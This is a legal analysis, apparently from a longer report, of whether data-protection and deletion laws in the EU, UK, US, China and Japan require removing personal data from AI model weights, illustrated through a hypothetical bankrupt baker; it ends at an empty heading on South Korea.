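In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case that bears on this question, although it did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about the transfer.

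Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for the recipient. But the duty to inform people applies when their data are collected, so the SRB was not exempt just because Deloitte, the recipient, didn't know who they were. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025) calls the court's approach relative because whether data are personal depends partly on who holds them.

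This helps a company that runs someone else's AI model and has no access to the training corpus. Suppose the model can output only the statement that a Lyon baker went bankrupt in 2011. A former customer might know who the baker was, but a software company in Oslo might have no reasonable way to find out. For the Oslo company, the statement may not be personal data.

The ruling helps much less if the model produces her name. Deloitte had codes but not the key, whereas an answer that says "Odile Marrenby went bankrupt" identifies her to anyone who reads it. So the ruling supports the EDPB in considering context and VISCHER in considering each application, but it does not support the general claim that weights hold no personal data.

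### When the training was unlawful

The Irish authority also asked what happens to a model if its developer had no legal basis for using the training data. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, the authority has to decide case by case whether running it is also unlawful. The earlier breach counts against the company when it claims a legitimate interest in running the model. If the authority orders the company to delete unlawfully processed data, the company can't keep using that data in the model.

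A different company that runs such a model is responsible for its own use of it. An authority will ask whether the company checked where the data came from, and whether a court or regulator had already found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the data. Even so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, examining how a model was trained would probably take an operator considerable effort.

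If the developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its use. Unlawful training then does not make the later use unlawful. This could tempt a company to train first and anonymise afterwards, but the authority can still act against the training, and the company must prove that the model is anonymous. Under Hamburg's thesis, every language model would be anonymous from the start.

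An authority that finds a breach can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, it may order erasure of the whole dataset or of the model. Such an order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would remedy the breach. Erasure of a large model seems very unlikely in a case about one bakery, but more plausible if the model was built largely from stolen medical records.

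National law can add to this. The EDPB cites a provision in Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

### What authorities and courts have done

The French regulator, CNIL, has issued the most practical guidance so far. Where a model is not anonymous, CNIL expects the developer to try to find out, with the person's help if necessary, whether the model has memorised their data. It prefers retraining when that is proportionate, and the developer can hold requests until its next training run. If retraining would cost too much, CNIL accepts filters that keep the data out of the model's answers. Marrenby could therefore have a valid claim over the weights and still receive only a filter.

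In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain a model, so neither the fine nor the appeal settles much about weights.

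Complaints by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, test the right to correction more directly. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the answer but not correct it, and that blocking would also suppress other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had said that he murdered two of his children, in a story that included true details such as his home town. Later versions searched the web and stopped repeating the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model.

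These complaints expose a weakness in relying on output controls alone. A filter can stop the false story, but Article 16 gives people a right to accurate data, and withholding someone's birthday doesn't provide the correct date. Retrieval may provide it.

Before Meta began training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It took into account that Meta had announced its plans, offered users a way to object, and would remove direct identifiers such as email addresses. The court also did not think that the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data prevented the training. This was a preliminary decision about training, and it doesn't settle what happens to data already in the weights for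 someone in Marrenby's position.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws, with the AI-related changes split between two amendments. The amendment to the AI Act, which postpones some of that law's deadlines, has been in force since July 2026 and does not change the right to erasure. The amendment to the GDPR is still a proposal. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. As of December 2026, Marrenby's request therefore falls under the existing GDPR.

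The central change would amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The new provision is Article 88c in the Commission's version and Article 88bis in the Council's. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and says companies could do almost anything with personal data in the context of AI. Cornelißen reads the text more narrowly, because a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, also states that all other conditions for legitimate interest continue to apply.

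The wording seems to support the narrower reading, though noyb has a point about the safeguards. The Council added a reference to the right to object, which people already have. For Marrenby, it probably becomes harder to argue that the training was unlawful, and her objection becomes more important.

The proposal would change more for sensitive data, such as information about health. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a mixed set of data as a block and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies. Read strictly, that ruling could cover nearly any large scraped corpus. The Council would allow sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally, if the company tries to avoid them and removes any it finds.

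The February draft also lets a company leave "memorised" data in a model if removing them would require re-engineering the model, but the company must prevent the data from affecting outputs or reaching third parties. Cornelißen describes a similar rule in the October position. So if the court notice mentioned that Marrenby had been ill, and the model had memorised that detail, the developer could keep the weights and filter the answers.

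This would put into law the distinction between removal and suppression. It is also hard to reconcile with Hamburg's thesis, since a rule about personal data memorised in a model makes sense only if models can hold such data. Developers would presumably argue that if a filter is enough for data about someone's illness, it should be enough for data about their bankruptcy. However, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, an earlier draft would have excluded data collected through users' prompts from the exception.

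The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected and that the Council kept the existing definition. A proposed Article 25a keeps part of the idea. According to Cornelißen, data that disguise people's identities would not count as personal for a third party who can't identify them, but passing the data to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download would find it hard to rule out such a recipient.

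### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so people there start with much the same rights to erasure, correction and objection. But the EDPB's opinion has no formal force in the UK. British courts may take account of EDPS v SRB but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the Brexit transition ended.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since moved British law a little further from EU law. It lists "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which a company no longer has to weigh its interest against people's rights. Training a commercial AI model is not on the list. If the Omnibus passes, EU law will name AI development as a possible legitimate interest and give developers an exception for leftover sensitive data. Neither change will apply in the UK unless the UK Parliament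 adopts something similar.

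## What do US deletion laws demand of a model?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 17 of the GDPR. Duffourc and colleagues describe American privacy law as a hodgepodge of federal laws for particular sectors, state statutes and court-made rules. The federal laws cover health records held by doctors and insurers, financial records held by banks, school records, and data that online services collect from young children. A parent can ask a school to delete an inaccurate record, but no federal statute lets an adult require an AI developer to remove a newspaper story about them from a model.

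State laws fill part of this gap by giving residents a right to have companies delete their data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also helps fill it by making some companies destroy models built from data they obtained or used unlawfully. California matters most among the states because many AI developers are based there and its legislature has dealt with AI systems directly.

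### California's right to delete

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects only California residents, so suppose Odile Marrenby has moved from Lyon to Sacramento. The act applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state and meet at least one of three size thresholds, such as annual revenue above roughly $25 million. It does not cover non-profits.

A company has 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 if it explains the delay. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations (2026), it can comply by permanently erasing the information, altering it so that nobody can reasonably link it to the person, or merging it into group statistics. A company that refuses because deletion is impossible or would take disproportionate effort must give the person the facts behind that claim.

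Until the end of 2026, the right covers only information the company collected from the person. Governor Newsom signed SB 923 in September, and from 1 January 2027 it will extend the right to information from any source. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) notes that Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already have this broader rule.

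SB 923 leaves in place a larger obstacle, which is that publicly available information does not count as personal information at all. The definition, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), covers:

- federal, state and local government records
- information that a company reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made public
- information passed on by someone the person told, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience

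The definition of personal information also excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public concern. The 2011 newspaper report on the bakery almost certainly counts as widely distributed media. In California the developer can therefore keep it in the corpus and the weights and use it in answers, whereas under the GDPR a published fact about Marrenby is still her personal data.

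The third item in the list is the broadest. If Marrenby mentions her divorce to a neighbour, who writes about it on an open blog, the developer can scrape the blog and keep the information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concludes in *Consumer privacy requests* (2026) that this item lets businesses keep any data they scrape from the internet. That slightly overstates the item, which would not cover a medical file that hackers stole and posted. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) would have removed the item, but a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026 and the session has since ended.

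### Personal information inside an AI system

California's AB 1008, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, concerns the forms personal information can take. An early version listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among them. Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can retrieve data about an identifiable person. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, compared language models to .zip files. She argued that a company could compress people's data into a model and sell the model, and that the law should treat this like selling a spreadsheet with the same contents.

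Her comparison is fair for whatever a model has memorised, since researchers have extracted a lot of text from model weights. She nevertheless changed the wording to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", which is now law. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, called the new wording "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill didn't define AI systems.

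Bauer-Kahan also dropped a clause that would have ended the public-information exemption for data gathered by automated scraping. As a result, AB 1008 states that an AI system can contain personal information but doesn't expand what counts as personal. Staff at the privacy agency thought it only restated existing law. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the agency's board that people could already ask to access, delete and correct personal information in AI systems.

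### Can a Californian demand a change to the weights?

The answer depends first on where the developer got the information. The table covers cases where the model can output the item and no other exception applies.

| Information about Marrenby | Right to delete in 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report of her bankruptcy | No, because it is public | No |
| Neighbour's open blog post about her divorce | No, because it is public | No |
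| Medical file that hackers posted online | No, because the developer didn't collect it from her | Yes |
| Illness she described to the developer's chatbot | Yes | Yes |

Marrenby therefore has no claim over the weights or anything else for most scraped data. SB 923 helps her only with scraped material that was never lawfully public. A developer may not know that its corpus contains such material, so she would probably have to find it herself.

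She is in a much better position with what she told the chatbot. Suppose the developer trained on that conversation and the model can now reveal her illness. The text of SB 923, as CalMatters (2026) reproduces it, keeps several exceptions, including one for solely internal uses that fit the person's expectations, but a model that answers questions from the public is hard to describe as solely internal. Another exception, for legal obligations, would let the developer keep the conversation itself if a court had ordered it to preserve its chat logs.

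If no exception applies, the developer must delete, and it is unclear what that means for a model. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, cite a legislative analysis of AB 1008 that suggests four ways to comply:

- filter what goes into and comes out of the system
- leave the person's information out of the training data
- fine-tune the model so that it stops producing the information
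- alter the model's parameters directly

Only the last two change the weights of an existing model, and under the analysis neither is compulsory, so a developer could choose a filter instead.

Marrenby could object that the regulations require the company to erase information "permanently and completely", and a filter erases nothing. The developer would reply that the law refers to systems capable of outputting personal information, and that a chatbot with a working filter can no longer do this. The developer's reading seems more likely to win for a chatbot that runs only on the developer's own computers, since the legislature's analysis lists filtering first. That reading is much weaker for weights that anyone can download, because recipients can run them without the filter.

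California also lets a company keep the data it needs to run a name-based filter. The company may retain a record of the deletion request so that the information stays deleted. If the information came from someone other than the requester, SB 923 also lets the company keep the minimum data necessary for that purpose.

Francis and colleagues expected the state's attorney general or the privacy agency to settle what AB 1008 requires. The agency's regulations for 2026 do not settle this, because their section on deletion requests does not mention models.

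If the chatbot falsely claims that Marrenby went to prison for fraud, her right to correct inaccurate information may be more useful than her right to delete. An invented conviction is neither truthful nor in any public record, so the public-information exemption shouldn't protect it. The company must weigh the evidence on both sides, and it would have no document to counter hers. If she wins, it must make sure the information stays corrected. The company could still argue that it doesn't "maintain" information the model makes up when asked. She might also sue for defamation, under different rules.

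### The Delete Act

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their personal data with one request. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The Act required the state's privacy agency to build a website for these requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public in January 2026. Since 1 August, brokers have had to act on the requests. They have 45 days to handle each one and must check every 45 days that they haven't acquired the person's data again. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) reported that more than 300,000 people were waiting in July for their data to be deleted.

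The platform affects AI models mainly through future training data. If a broker deletes Marrenby's profile, the broker can't sell it to a developer next year, but a model already trained on the profile stays the same. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) makes brokers disclose whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI or shared it with them, which could help people find out where their data went.

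An AI developer is probably not a broker merely because its chatbot answers questions about people. Most of the information the chatbot has about them is public, so it falls outside the definition of personal information. A company that trained a model on private profiles and sold access to them would be much closer to being a broker, and Bauer-Kahan's comparison with a compressed spreadsheet fits that case well.

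Enforcement has begun with simpler matters. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to honour requests made through DROP and to pay $36,400 for registering late.

### Model deletion orders

The FTC can order a company to delete a model's weights as well as the data used to train it. Its power comes mainly from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and from the federal law on children's online privacy. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. It has since used this remedy in several settlements.

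An FTC settlement required Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It also had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The complaint also alleged that the company combined faces extracted from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, and that it kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them.

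WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. In a 2022 case, the FTC alleged that the company collected names, birth dates, weights and records of what children ate without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had collected unlawfully from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

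Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. It built a database of images, many of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In its December 2023 settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties that had received them to do the same. The FTC objected chiefly to Rite Aid's careless use of the technology, so the remedy can apply even when a company did not collect its data by deceit.

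FTC settlements have also covered other kinds of data. In 2023 the education company Edmodo agreed to destroy models built from children's data collected without valid consent, and the camera maker Ring agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to delete browsing data and the algorithms it had derived from them. The FTC required less of Amazon, which had kept children's Alexa recordings after parents asked for their deletion. Amazon's 2023 settlement required it to delete certain recordings and stop using data covered by deletion requests to improve its products, but not to destroy Alexa's existing speech models.

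None of this gives Marrenby a right to erasure. She can complain to the FTC, but she can't sue under the FTC Act or force the agency to act. The agency has to allege that the company broke the law, and lawfully copying a newspaper story doesn't become illegal because she wants the story forgotten. A deletion order also removes the whole model, including what it learned from people who never objected.

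Destroying a model is blunt, but a regulator can verify it much more easily than machine unlearning. The models in these cases were built for narrow purposes, largely from the disputed data. Several of the orders, however, cover models developed even partly from such data. Read literally, that wording could require a developer to destroy a general-purpose model because its trillions of training tokens included a few unlawfully collected conversations. Because these companies settled, the cases didn't establish whether a court would impose that on a developer that contested it.

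### Does the First Amendment protect the model's memory?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and the Supreme Court has long protected people who publish true information that they obtained lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's full name after the police released it by mistake. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it treated creating and sharing information as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed.

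Opponents of compelled deletion build on these cases. They argue that if a newspaper may print that Marrenby went bankrupt, and a reader may repeat it, the government needs a very strong reason to make a developer remove the same fact from a model. The law professor Eugene Volokh made this argument in general terms in 2000, calling information privacy a right to have the government stop people from speaking about you. Industry groups argued similarly against the scraping clause in AB 1008. They said that public information does not become private just because a machine collected it, and that the clause would violate the right to receive and share it.

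Defenders of privacy law reply that most of it regulates what businesses do with data, much as other laws regulate what they do with chemicals or customers' money. Neil Richards, another law professor, has argued that ordinary rules on commercial data are therefore mostly constitutional. *Sorrell* is consistent with this view. Vermont had singled out drug marketers while letting many others use the same records, and the Court indicated that a broader privacy law with only narrow exceptions would be a different case. In 2021 an Illinois judge let a lawsuit proceed against Clearview AI, which had made face-recognition data from photos on the public web. The judge accepted that making this data involved some speech but held that the state could still require consent.

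The reply works best when a company obtained data by breaking a promise or a consent rule. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. An order to destroy Everalbum's face recognition models is similar because it responds to how the company treated its users and leaves the company free to build a new model lawfully.

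It works much less well for the bankruptcy. A rule that made a developer remove a true, lawfully published fact because the person it describes disliked it would target the content of the model's answers and also deprive readers of the information. The developer would still have to persuade a court that those answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech.

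Home addresses fall between these cases, because they are true and often public, but disclosing them can put people in danger. New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses. Data brokers challenged the law under the First Amendment, and appealed after a federal judge refused to strike it down in November 2024.

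## What do China, Japan and other countries demand when a person asks to be forgotten?

Odile Marrenby may have a claim over the model's weights under the GDPR, but in California she mostly has none. Chinese and Japanese law directly address what a company must do when it can't realistically delete the data, which the GDPR's article on erasure leaves open. South Korea's regulator has addressed this in guidance. In each example below, Marrenby lives in the country discussed, and a local court and a local newspaper published the news of her bankruptcy.

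### China's right to deletion

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has applied since November 2021. Article 47, in the translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, requires a company to delete personal information on its own initiative if:

- it has achieved its purpose, can't achieve it, or no longer needs the information for it
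- it has stopped providing the service, or the retention period has run out
- the person withdraws consent
- it handled the information unlawfully or in breach of an agreement
- another law or regulation requires deletion

If the company hasn't deleted the information, the person can demand that it do so. A company that refuses must explain why, and the person can then sue.

Nobody asked for Marrenby's consent, so she would start with Article 27, which covers public information. A company may handle lawfully published information "within a reasonable scope" without consent, unless the person clearly refuses. If the handling has a major influence on the person's rights and interests, the company needs consent from the start.

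On paper, Article 27 gives Marrenby a stronger position than she would have in Europe, where a developer can answer an objection by showing compelling grounds to continue. Article 27 has no such balancing step. Once Marrenby refuses, the developer needs another legal basis to keep handling her data. Without one, further handling is unlawful, which is a ground for deletion under Article 47.

Chinese courts have been less predictable than the text of the law suggests. In two cases from before the PIPL took effect, a person sued a company that had republished court judgments naming that person. An appeal court in Suzhou sided with the person, and one in Beijing sided with the company. Both companies ran databases, so they could simply have removed a document.

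A developer could reply that its weights contain no personal information. The PIPL does not cover anonymised information, but its definition requires that it be impossible to distinguish specific people or restore the information. The EDPB's test for an anonymous model considers only the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Read literally, the Chinese definition is stricter, and one successful extraction of Marrenby's details would defeat the developer's claim.

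### When deletion is "technically hard"

The second paragraph of Article 47 covers cases where deletion is "technically hard to realize" or a retention period set by law has not expired. The company must then stop all handling of the information except storing it and keeping it secure.

Letting a company store data but not otherwise handle it works well for a backup tape, which the company can lock away and never read again. It works badly for a model in daily use, because the PIPL's definition of handling includes "use" and "provision", and a model uses many of the same weights for every request. If those weights hold information about Marrenby, the developer arguably uses it every time the model runs. On that reading, the developer could store the model but not operate it, so failing to delete one baker's data would force it to shut down the whole service. The clause seems intended to relieve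 companies, but it would then be harsher than the duty to delete.

The more plausible reading is that the developer has to stop handling Marrenby's information in particular. A model answering a question about the weather isn't handling her information in any useful sense, even if it uses some of the same weights. The developer could then keep the model running and use a filter to block answers about her. This reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but it protects her only if the filter works, and it offers her little protection if the developer has published the weights.

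Mo (2024), in *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models*, argues instead that language models should not qualify for the clause. Mo cites the legal scholar Cheng Xiao, who gives the example of cloud storage from which a company can't delete personal information without wiping all of a user's data. On this account, deletion is technically hard only if existing technology can't do it or can do it only at unreasonable cost. Mo thinks progress in machine unlearning keeps language models out of that category, and worries that reading the clause broadly would weaken the right to erasure.

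Mo then widens the meaning of deletion. A developer should first consider physically removing the information. If that is too difficult, "logical erasure" would be enough, meaning that the information stays in the system but the system no longer outputs it. Mo supports this reading with an earlier national standard, GB/T 35273-2020, which defines deletion as removing information from the systems used in daily business so that nobody can retrieve or access it.

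Mo's confidence in unlearning looks too optimistic, given how often further training or compression has brought back supposedly forgotten material. The proposal for logical erasure is more persuasive, though in practice it leads to much the same result as the more plausible reading of the infeasibility clause, with the developer keeping the weights and suppressing the answers. Under the clause, the developer has failed to delete the information and must restrict its handling, whereas under Mo's proposal it has complied in full. But Mo also requires that there no longer be any possibility of the information coming out. Researchers have extracted long passages from commercial models despite their filters, and a developer that relied on a filter that let the information through would fail Mo's test.

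It may also be hard to identify which company has to act. Mo distinguishes a chatbot offered directly to the public from a model that a business customer uses through the developer's interface. In the second case, the customer decides why and how to process the information, so Marrenby's request goes to the customer, which usually can't change the model's weights.

If the chatbot invents a prison sentence for Marrenby, Mo thinks there is nothing to delete and would rely mainly on technical progress to solve the problem. That seems to give up too early, because Article 46 of the PIPL lets people have incorrect information corrected, whether or not the error came from a document in the corpus.

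### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers need consent or another legal basis to train on personal information, and they must promptly handle people's requests to see, copy, correct, supplement or delete their information. The Measures do not specify whether deletion must extend to a model's weights.

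A separate provision requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, which changes its weights. The stricter April 2023 draft would have required filtering, and then further training within three months to prevent the model from generating the content again. The final version dropped the deadline. If a chatbot revealed Marrenby's medical history, this provision could give the authorities a reason to demand retraining, but it applies only if the content is unlawful and gives her no right to choose the remedy.

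A Chinese regulation on network data that took effect in January 2025 also covers scraping. According to Mo, a company must delete or anonymise personal information that its automated tools unavoidably collect if the information is unnecessary or was collected without the required consent. The regulation repeats the PIPL's exception for cases where this is technically hard, so the same uncertainty arises once a model has trained on the information.

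China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It is only a recommended standard, but it matters in practice because providers must assess their services' security before registering them with the authorities. It calls for developers to have consent or another legal basis before training on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Users must have a way to stop the provider from training on what they type. The standard also sets tests for the model's answers. Because its controls apply mostly to training data and outputs, it offers little help to a person who asks for their information to be removed from an existing model.

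### Japan's rights to correction and cessation of use

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) generally lets companies collect and use personal information without consent, as long as they specify their purpose and make it known. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) lists the main exceptions, which include collecting sensitive information and passing personal data to others. Marrenby therefore can't demand erasure merely because nobody asked for her consent.

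Article 34 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets a person have data about them corrected, supplemented or deleted if it is factually wrong. Article 35 lets them demand that a company stop using their data or erase it if the company improperly obtained or used it, or went beyond its stated purpose. An amendment that took full effect in April 2022 widened these rights, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *令和３年改正個人情報保護法について* (2022). They now also apply when the company no longer needs the data, after a serious leak, or when the company's handling of the data is likely to harm the person's rights or legitimate interests.

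Japan also has an infeasibility rule. If stopping the use or erasing the data would be very expensive or otherwise difficult, the company may instead take other measures that protect the person's rights. This rule suits AI models much better than China's clause because it doesn't require all use to stop. A developer could argue that a working output filter is such a measure, and Marrenby could dispute whether it protects her well enough.

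Marrenby's larger difficulty is that these rights cover only "retained personal data", which means information in a collection organised for looking up particular people. Chat logs filed under a user's account qualify, but a mass of scraped web pages probably doesn't, and a model's weights have no entry for anyone. Her request could therefore fail for both the corpus and the model before anyone considers how hard removal would be.

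Bankruptcy data shows how much organising information this way matters. Japan publishes bankruptcies in its official gazette, and in 2019 a website put the names and addresses on a searchable map. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which enforces the APPI, intervened and the site closed. The PPC's guidelines now include a similar example of improper use, in which someone gathers scattered bankruptcy notices into an online database when this will foreseeably provoke unlawful discrimination. Marrenby would have a good claim against such a site, but a much weaker one against a chatbot that occasionally mentions her bankruptcy, even though a lender could learn the same fact from either.

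### When trained parameters are not personal information

The PPC's published questions and answers on the APPI describe trained parameters, or weights, as coefficients that a model uses to produce its output. The PPC says that parameters trained on many people's information are not personal information as long as no correspondence remains between the parameters and a specific individual.

Kurita (2025), in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, applies the same condition to training datasets as well as parameters. If either meets it, the APPI's restrictions on passing personal data to others or sending it abroad don't apply. A developer could then sell or publish the model without asking the people whose information the developer had used.

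The condition is sensible but doesn't settle how to tell whether a model retains a correspondence to a person. A model that sorts photographs of cats may retain none, even if some photographs had names attached, but if a model answers "Who is Odile Marrenby?" with an account of her bankruptcy, it has kept a correspondence that any user can see. Developers might reply that the correspondence arises only in the answer, but that argument is no stronger here than it would be in defense of Hamburg's position.

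Japan's starting point is therefore closer to Hamburg's than to the EDPB's, because it treats weights as outside the law when they have no remaining correspondence to a specific person. But it has not adopted Hamburg's general claim that language models store no personal data. How much this protects a developer depends on how the PPC would test for a remaining correspondence, and its answer sets no threshold.

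Kurita prefers to regulate the output. He thinks strict consent rules for scraping would be prohibitively expensive and could bias models, because reliable publishers would be more likely to withhold their material than people who spread false information. He also thinks most of the harm arises when someone uses the model. Private facts in an answer may infringe privacy under Japanese civil law, even if the model generated them statistically. This approach is reasonable for Marrenby's bankruptcy, but she would have to notice the answer and bring a claim herself.

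### What the PPC told OpenAI

In June 2023 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information, such as medical history and criminal records, without consent. According to the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, the main demand was that OpenAI delete such information as soon as possible, and at the latest before processing it into training datasets.

According to Kurita, OpenAI had to try to avoid collecting sensitive information, reduce any it had collected as soon as possible, and, before building the dataset, delete or de-identify any it still found. If a person or Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission asked it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site, it had to comply unless it had a legitimate reason to refuse.

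All four steps come before training. The last gives people some influence over future models, but the warning did not require OpenAI to remove anything from existing weights. Kurita adds that following the steps would not necessarily make the collection lawful, because the APPI had no exception for accidentally scraping sensitive data.

### Japan's 2026 amendment

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an amendment creating such an exception on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). Some criminal provisions take effect on 17 January 2027. The parts that matter most for AI take effect on a date the cabinet will choose, no later than 17 July 2028, so the old consent rules still apply in December 2026.

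The amendment does not regulate generative AI by name, but Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI*, expect it to affect AI companies widely, mainly through a new concept that English summaries translate as "statistical processing" or "statistical creation". The concept covers producing statistics and similar analysis from large datasets, and A&O Shearman reads it as including AI training. For this purpose, companies will be able to share personal data without consent. They will also be able to collect sensitive information that is already public, which addresses one of the legal doubts about scraping described in Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)*.

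The companies must publish what they are doing, and the recipient may use the data only for the disclosed purpose and can't pass them on. The International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* adds that the parties need a written agreement. The PPC still has to specify which activities pose a low enough risk. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* calls the new concept "not a free pass" and says the amendment changes particular consent rules without giving Japan a general European-style list of legal bases.

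The exception caused the main dispute in the Diet. Watanabe (2026) explains in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* that it can cover medical histories that include names and addresses. The lower house's committee attached a 14-point resolution to the bill. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the governing coalition passed the bill with support from two opposition parties.

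Supporters can argue that when a hospital record is used to estimate how often a drug fails, the resulting statistic reveals nothing about the patient. That argument works for a narrow medical model but is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may memorise the record and repeat it. If the PPC's rules require outputs that don't relate to a specific person, the exception would make training easier, but developers would have to limit how much personal data their models memorise to stay within it.

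Companies that abuse the exception can face a new financial penalty, but only if they received money or something else of value for the violation, failed to take reasonable care, and significantly harmed people's rights and interests. The violation must also affect more than 1,000 people.

The amendment also strengthens erasure rights for two groups. Children under 16 will be able to demand that a company stop using or erase their data without having to show grounds such as a breach of the law. People will also be able to make a company stop using data on their faces, or on similar features that can be recorded without their noticing, even if the company acted lawfully. The amendment makes it easier for companies to train on data about adults like Marrenby, and it gives these adults no new right to have that data removed from a model's weights.

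### South Korea's 2025 guidance

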